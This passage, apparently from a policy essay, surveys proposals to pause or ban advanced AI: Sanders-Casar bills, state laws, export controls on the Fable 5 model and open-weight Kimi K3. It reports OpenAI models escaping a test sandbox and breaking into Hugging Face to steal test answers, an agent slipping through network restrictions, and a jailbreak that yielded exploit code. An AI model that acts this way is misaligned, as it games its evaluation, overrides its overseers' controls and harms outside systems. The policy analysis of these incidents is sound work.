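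More than 1,000 executives and scientists signed, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, one of the signers, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt.

Stop AI, a protest group whose members have been arrested for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, demands a permanent ban rather than a pause.

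In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a much shorter statement. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists widely agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

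The prohibition could end, so it was strictly speaking a moratorium, though newspapers called it a ban. People who expected the prohibition never to end could also sign the statement, which probably helped it attract such a mixed group. But the statement did not explain how to recognise superintelligence before somebody built it, or who would stop a company that kept trying to build it.

Later proposals were more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to limit AI training. In Britain, a member of Parliament introduced a bill to ban AI that could seriously damage national security by circumventing or displacing human authorities. The bill would also restrict the steps leading to such systems. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

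### A moratorium on data centres

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would limit AI by stopping companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average use of 16,000 American homes, if they have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI computing.

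Before the moratorium could end, Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or receive subsidies, and nearby communities would have the power to reject them. Meeting every condition might take many years, and even then the halt would continue unless Congress expressly ended it. People worried about human extinction and people worried about electricity prices could both support the bill.

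The bill would slow the growth of computing power, but existing data centres could keep running and companies could still train new models in them. It would also slow harmless uses of AI, because the same data centres serve hospitals and schools as well as laboratories trying to build superintelligence.

Sanders anticipated the objection that construction would move abroad, so the bill would require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips and other computing equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws covering all these conditions, so most foreign buyers would lose access to American hardware. The bill has not become law, but in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders' office counted more than 100 communities with their own moratoria and 12 states considering one.

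### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The sponsors released the text on 23 September, and the bill is now S. 5493 in the Senate.

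The definition of superintelligence changed during those three weeks. In their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. On the day they published it, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person. A ban on systems that match human performance might have applied to Astra immediately.

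Under the later text, a system counts as superintelligence if it outperforms people in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This second test depends on a system's abilities, so a company could break the law without intending harm. Regulators would need to judge those abilities without letting the system demonstrate them.

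The bill would also ban any system with even one "precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and changing the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

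This part of the bill reaches well beyond superintelligence. Casar said he did not want to pause all AI and was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But he and Sanders said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the bill's list of traits. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw models already in use. A court might interpret the traits more narrowly, but a company whose managers faced prison could hardly count on that.

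### What the pause would cover

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations. A limit of this kind is called a compute threshold. Engineers often estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model learns from short pieces of text called tokens. For each token, training takes about six operations per weight, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The pause would cover that model, but California's safety law, which starts at 10²⁶ operations, would not.

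A threshold based on the size of a training run is easier to check than one based on intelligence, because a company can calculate the size before starting the run. But officials would have to keep lowering the threshold as training became more efficient.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This gives the president a lot of influence over how long the pause lasts. An administration hostile to AI could leave posts empty, while one friendly to the industry could fill them quickly and write weak rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. The bill would therefore ban one class of AI and require licenses for much of the rest.

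Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The department would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence and work with the State Department on international agreements to ban it.

### Downloaded models and the ban on possession

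The 2023 letter was addressed to laboratories, but the bill's ban on systems with precursor traits applies to everyone. As Reason describes it, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. Under that wording, someone who kept a downloaded model with a listed trait on a home computer would break the law even without using it, whereas the *Volstead Act* let Americans keep liquor at home.

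As with earlier bans on use, universities and cloud companies would probably obey, while copies on private drives would be much harder to find. The ban would also give the government grounds to act against websites that distribute the weights.

The words "can easily be modified" in the sponsors' first summary raise another problem for open-weight developers. ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the text of an earlier federal bill, uses almost the same phrase in its definition of superintelligence. Because outsiders can alter published weights, a test based on easy modification would affect open models more, though it could also cover a hosted model that its owner could easily strengthen.

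### Support, objections and a narrower bill

Some people who work at AI companies support the ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Cappelletti gave the bill little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump has repeatedly described AI as a race, and said that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

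Other critics of the industry think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. He accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban by one country acting alone (Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

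Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A US law could not close laboratories in China, but it would still stop much of the most advanced work, because several of the leading AI companies are American. How much time it gained would depend on how far behind foreign laboratories were.

By November, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and he hoped Republicans might support it. The day before he first called for such a ban, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

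A ban on self-improvement would not affect ordinary chatbots, which makes it easier to defend than a ban on the full list of precursors. But legislators would have to decide how much AI assistance to allow in AI development. An engineer who asks a model to fix one line of training code is using AI to build AI. If the law allowed that, inspectors would need to determine when a series of small permitted tasks had become an automated research programme. In 2000, Bill Joy foresaw much the same difficulty for inspectors.

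### The attempt to stop AI in court

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

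A lawsuit doesn't need a majority in Congress, and the warnings make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But the plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge that a law about business practices allows such a broad order. Even if they win, the order would bind only the developers they sued.

### The state laws

Reformists first sought stricter laws than the ones they got. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down large models under their own control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on publication and reporting. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

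| Law | Takes effect | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
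| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these laws limits how capable a model may be. A company can disclose that its model is dangerous and keep building a stronger one, provided it meets its other legal duties. The Illinois audits are the first outside checks that any state has required of these companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

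The revenue limits exempt start-ups and university laboratories from the heaviest duties. They make sense if only rich companies can afford to train dangerous models, but a small firm that adapts a powerful downloaded model may have almost no revenue. California's law has no general exemption for open-weight models, so a large developer must publish safety information whether it sells access or gives the weights away. But after release, the developer cannot make the people who download the weights follow its safety framework.

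Developers based abroad are not exempt if they offer their models in these states, but the laws can be hard to enforce against them. Clearview AI, for example, has continued to operate despite large European fines. A Chinese laboratory with no office or bank account in the United States could publish weights on a website and ignore a demand for a safety report. New York's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation, would not worry a very large company much either, though the publicity might.

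### What Congress might add

Three larger reform proposals were before Congress at the start of December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Officials could then refuse, but a model can cause harm inside a company before its release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

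The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what abolitionists want, because it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. A very strict limit would amount to a pause. The draft is still a reform, since officials could set a generous limit or none at all, but it would give them a power that no state law provides.

Members of Congress have also proposed smaller measures. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). Applied strictly, the shutdown requirement could stop companies from publishing the weights of their most advanced models, because the companies could not shut down other people's copies. The Stop Rogue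 AI Act would have the federal standards agency write guidelines for organisations that use AI agents, but Common Dreams points out that the guidelines would be voluntary.

A federal approval system could stop an American company from releasing new model weights, and it could forbid American businesses from using an unapproved foreign model. It would do little about a foreign developer that does no business in the United States.

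### Does reform help or hinder a ban?

Abolitionists can see these laws as steps toward a ban. Incident reports show the public what went wrong, and whistleblowers can describe what companies leave out. An experienced regulator could enforce a halt far sooner than one that Congress had just created. Reforms that shift power in this way come close to what Gorz meant by non-reformist reforms.

Elizabeth Heyrick's warning about gradualism supports the opposite view. Once a government approves models, companies can cite the approval as proof that the danger is under control, and politicians can say they have acted. This worry has some support from the history of gene splicing, where the scientists' own rules helped head off legislation. A chartered company would also have a valuable asset to defend, as licensed liquor sellers did after Prohibition.

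Abolitionists' clearest evidence against reform comes from companies' voluntary commitments. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office listed promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work if their models outgrew their safeguards. It said none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web. Companies cannot abandon a state law as easily as a voluntary promise, but the laws passed so far do not require them to stop work.

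California's SB 53 had been in force for eight months when Sanders and Casar announced their ban, so the law did not remove all the pressure for one. The campaign for a ban may have helped reformists by making approval systems look moderate, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the alarming incidents that summer.

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive powerful AI. Technical barriers might keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, or people might ban the research. Powerful systems might also have goals that do not lead them to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Governments have strong reasons not to ban something so useful, but the paper suggests that accidents could win support for a ban.

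The events of 2026 partly fit that suggestion. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, two members of Congress introduced the kill switch bill, and in September Sanders and Casar cited the episode as a reason for their ban. The accident therefore helped both reformists and supporters of a ban. A company can usually respond to an accident by promising better safeguards, and legislators may find that easier to accept than closing an industry.

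Waiting for an accident is also a dangerous strategy, because the accident must be serious enough to change people's minds but small enough to survive. The ozone hole was both, and governments had time to act. After an engineered epidemic, they might not. Campaigners can at least draft a bill in advance, so that they are not still debating definitions when public attention begins to fade.

### The case against pausing

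In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI risk, held a debate on whether to pause AI development. The researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that safety researchers learn by studying capable models, so a pause would slow safety research too. She also feared a "hardware overhang", in which companies would keep buying chips during the pause and could then use them all at once when it ended, producing a sudden jump in capability.

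The overhang is a serious objection to a pause like the one in the 2023 letter, which did not restrict chips. It is a weaker objection to the data centre moratorium, because companies could not fill new data centres with chips while they waited. Belrose's first point depends on how much researchers can learn from existing models. They clearly have a lot left to learn from those models, but some dangers may appear only in stronger ones.

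Some participants preferred what the blogger Scott Alexander called a "surgical pause". Developers would continue until models were close to becoming dangerous, then stop while safety researchers studied them. This would reserve the available time for the most relevant models, but governments would have to recognise the right moment and companies would have to obey just when their products were most valuable. Casar's proposed ban on self-improvement involves a similar judgement about timing.

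The writer Ben Landau-Taylor has made the broader charge that the AI safety movement sped up AI development, and there is some evidence for it. OpenAI's founders worried about dangerous AI, and former OpenAI staff who wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in building advanced AI and helping DeepMind get funding. Ambitious people who hear warnings that a machine could become extraordinarily powerful may also conclude that it is worth building.

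It is uncertain how much difference this made. Better chips would probably have attracted investors anyway, and most of the key ideas were public. The charge also applies more to people who responded to the danger by founding companies than to those who asked governments to stop those companies. Still, it suggests that campaigners should be careful about describing superintelligence as a prize, especially to a president who already wants his country to win it.

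In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should instead reform institutions and invest in resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. They recommend this because they expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the models improve, and so to set the pace of AI's effects. They agree that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume it will end in superintelligence.

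Resilience helps against models that nobody can withdraw, but it is hard to see how a hospital or a government would prepare for a system that could overpower humanity. An abolitionist could support resilience against existing models while trying to ban stronger ones, though the two efforts would compete for legislators' time.

### What the public wants

American laws may not reflect how worried the public is about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll the month before found that 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither result measures support for a ban. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might be satisfied with safety tests, and the "somewhat concerned" include people who rarely think about the subject.

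A 2025 poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines supporters of a conditional moratorium with supporters of a permanent ban. The word "proven" also makes agreement easy, because few people would choose to build something before anybody knew it was safe. A better test would be whether respondents still wanted a ban if it made useful products worse or if China refused to join.

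Voters have shown stronger feelings about data centres. In November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Many opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Their votes can delay the buildings that AI companies need, but a voter who objects to a data centre nearby may not object to one in another state.

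## Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3: a hosted model switched off and a downloadable one that could not be

On the evening of 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable AI models, and by midnight nobody could use it. Six weeks later the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of a rival model, Kimi K3. Fable was a hosted model, but anyone could download K3, so no government could have withdrawn it in the same way.

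### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was open only to trusted partners working on computer defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts.

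Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. Researchers at Amazon still jailbroke Fable, meaning they got around its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

After learning of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one of its own employees in the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

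Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the jailbreak had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, and all could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Officials may have had another reason to worry. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that anonymous sources said they feared a group linked to China might use the jailbreak to reach Mythos's abilities.

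### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the law firm knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

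The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. That regulation was an odd basis for the order, which also covered Canadians and Britons.

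The order's larger weakness was that people who use a hosted model send prompts and receive answers, but never receive the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

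The government could reply that access lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, by asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court. Engineers can also reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

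An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later. The order had worked despite its doubtful legal basis. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A government that controls access to a company's home market can get a hosted model switched off long before a judge decides whether the order was lawful.

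### The terms of return

White House adviser David Sacks soon said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable back on sale, according to InfoQ (2026). On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

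In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupts ordinary programming more often. The department kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The halt was therefore a moratorium that ended in reform, although the government did not set out at the start the conditions for ending it.

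Much of the criticism concerned procedure. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI models. Members of Congress wrote to question the new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). Spencer Fane objects that the settlement gives no criteria for restoring the controls and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

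Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a fair and transparent process. It also warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new frontier releases. Some abolitionists would like that result. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who called the order "cartoonish", speculated that people who fear human extinction might welcome it for slowing AI development.

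The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus told his followers that earlier limits on software exports, such as those on encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. But the encryption program PGP was already on computers around the world when officials investigated its author, whereas Fable's weights had stayed under Anthropic's control. The resemblance to earlier cases lies more in how customers reacted, since Napster's closure had also favoured file-sharing systems that nobody could switch off. The Japanese AI company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate" (Lawfare). If governments often interrupt hosted models without warning, careful businesses will have good reason to keep a downloaded one.

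### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's pauses

The July break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, got out of an isolated system and entered Hugging Face's computers to steal the test's answers, according to OpenAI (2026).

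Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, which it could do because it had never published the weights.

OpenAI announced in August that it had also paused some of its own training for two weeks. Its new procedures require monitoring software to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Staff must then pause the training or test if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)).

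A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in training reached a public chatbot service through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). The pause was to last until the company had confirmed the gap was closed and had tested the system further. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI has since barred internet access during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). In November it said a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds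 of an order.

OpenAI's decision to pause is notable because no leading company did so when campaigners asked in 2023. It shows that a large developer can interrupt frontier training and survive. But OpenAI chose when to stop, set its own test for resuming and expected to restart soon. It might resist a pause of several years much more strongly, especially if its competitors kept working.

### Why nobody could recall Kimi K3

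Moonshot published K3's weights on Hugging Face on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It would fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

If the Commerce Department had sent Moonshot a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, Moonshot, a Chinese company, could have ignored it. Even if Moonshot had obeyed by closing its service and taking down the download page, everyone who already had the file would still have had a working model. The department has more power over Hugging Face, an American company, and could perhaps have made it delete the page, but other websites, including foreign ones, could then have offered the same file.

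K3's size gives governments some influence over its use. A data-centre chip with 288 gigabytes of memory, among the largest capacities available, can hold less than a fifth of the model, so running K3 at a useful speed takes at least six of these chips. Most users will therefore pay a cloud company to run it, and a government can give orders to cloud companies within its territory. A criminal group with enough money for its own server, or a foreign intelligence service, could keep running K3 despite such orders.

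Once Moonshot uploaded the file, nobody could recall K3. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), had shown a countdown to the upload in days, hours and minutes. The Chinese government could have forbidden the release before then, and it could still forbid Moonshot to publish a successor.

### LLaMA and California's shutdown clause

Meta lost control of the weights of its LLaMA language models in 2023 after a single leak. It announced the models that February and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, which researchers and most businesses could download.

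California's legislators faced the same problem with SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Developers of open-weight models feared that this requirement would cover copies they did not control, so the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, limited it to models and modified versions that the developer controlled.

That change made the duty possible to fulfil, but it also let developers escape the duty for any copies of a model they gave away. Other parts of the bill, such as the duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, would still have applied to the decision to publish.

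### Schneier's case for defence

Bruce Schneier draws a much broader conclusion from the Hugging Face breach and K3. He compares AI models to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher did not want. OpenAI's models had a test to pass and stole the answers. People can forbid stealing the answers next time, but they can never list every unwanted way to reach a goal.

Schneier also thinks that many other models could have done the same. An AI system's performance depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model tools and controls its input. He reports that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's discoveries of software flaws with a smaller, cheaper model and a better harness. He says that K3 rivals the American models and that any remaining American lead is only a few months. He therefore considers all attempts at control futile, including kill switches, export controls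 on chips and pauses in research. Most apply in one country and do not affect a model on a private computer. He wants the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced cyber abilities, so that defenders can have the best tools.

Some of this is persuasive, since nobody can control K3 through Moonshot any longer and Anthropic's own tests showed that weaker models could repeat what Amazon had made Fable do. But repeating a known discovery is easier than making it first, because the researchers know there is something to find, so Aisle's result is weaker evidence that a small model could find as many new flaws as Mythos. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That gap could give defenders useful time if they received the stronger models first.

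Schneier's strongest evidence that restrictions can backfire comes from Hugging Face. While investigating the attack, the company could not get help from OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models, because both companies limit such work. It used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access. Such programmes can reduce the harm that restrictions do to defenders, but only if defenders get approval before they are attacked, and a small hospital may never apply. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued after the breach that every defender should have broad access to AI.

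Schneier goes too far when he treats every form of control as equally futile. Anthropic switched off Fable within hours, and OpenAI halted its own training twice. In both cases the model was still on computers the company controlled. K3 shows that a halt confined to American companies would leave a strong Chinese developer at work, but it does not show that a halt covering both countries would fail. Schneier's view that worldwide regulation feels impossible today is a judgement about politics.

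His account of genies also gives a reason to stop building stronger models. If nobody can specify a goal completely, a more capable model will have more ways to do something its owner did not want. Using AI for defence doesn't remove that danger, because a bank that protects its network with a powerful AI agent is relying on the same kind of system that attacked Hugging Face.

AI is already helping defenders a great deal. Mythos had found 23,019 software issues by June, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ. People still have to check and fix each one, and many owners of old equipment never install the fixes. Even so, software is unusually easy to defend, because a company can send the same fix to millions of machines overnight. Nobody can protect people against an engineered virus that quickly. Schneier's advice therefore suits cyberattacks, which he is writing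 about, better than the other dangers that make people want a pause.

### How far a restriction on open weights could reach

American export rules have mostly not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued controls on the weights of some advanced models but excluded those that developers had made public (*The Open-Weight Paradox*). The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Export law also has a general exception for widely available software, which protects a free, public download better than a paid service like Fable.

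An article in Just Security opposes export controls on open models. It argues that the controls would end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The International Center for Law & Economics looks for chokepoints in the services through which people use AI, including cloud platforms and identity checks (*You Can't Export Control the Future*).

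For a Chinese model such as K3, the American government would need to restrict what comes into the country. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department block technology from foreign adversaries. The department used that power in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans, but it did not punish people who kept their existing copies. Model weights may be harder to block, because the law behind the order exempts "informational materials". Judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Congress could avoid that exemption by passing a new law, as it later did for TikTok, though courts would still have to consider whether the law violated free speech rights.

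Even a valid American ban would affect some groups much more than others.

| Who must obey | What the ban could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| American websites that host models | New downloads from those sites | Foreign websites and existing copies |
| American cloud companies | Rented access to the model | Private servers and foreign cloud companies |
| Government contractors and operators of essential services | Most of their own use | Use by everyone else |
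| Private individuals | Open use and sharing | Secret use at home |

The Republican chairs of two House committees have proposed rules for the third group. In a report of 20 November 2026, they said American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to customise. They named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record. They also want the United States to develop more open models of its own.

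Contractors would probably obey rules like these, which would make the country less dependent on Chinese suppliers. But more American open models would mean more weights that nobody can recall. The chairs are reformists with a national aim, and half of their plan would alarm someone who fears capable open models, whoever makes them.

A second article in Just Security argues that export controls, especially those on chipmaking equipment, can still delay rivals and make it harder for them to reach the frontier, but that they can no longer determine which country leads in AI because developers everywhere can build on published models.

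### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Schneier writes that an open model like K3 cannot have guardrails. A developer cannot impose a filter on a model running on somebody else's computer, but it can change what the model learns before anyone downloads it.

Moonshot did this with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web reported that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, doubling its failure rate. But K3 had scored only 33 per cent, so the new model was still far better at hacking. Much of what an attacker needs is general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model less useful.

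Unlike Fable's classifiers, this kind of reform doesn't require anyone to watch the users, because the knowledge is missing from every copy of the model. It is less secure than the classifiers, though, because people who have the weights can train the model on the missing material themselves. Moonshot waited until 4 November to publish K3.1 Pro's weights, 12 days after customers could first use the model. Until then, it could still have switched the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable.

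## What people can do with released weights if the developers stop

If the leading American AI companies stopped training new models, as campaigners asked in 2023, people who had already downloaded open-weight models could still use and alter them. Whether anyone could build something much stronger would depend largely on who else had to stop. Moonshot and several other companies that publish weights also train models on a large scale, so they could do far more than a hobbyist with a copy of Kimi K3.

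### Running, altering and shrinking existing models

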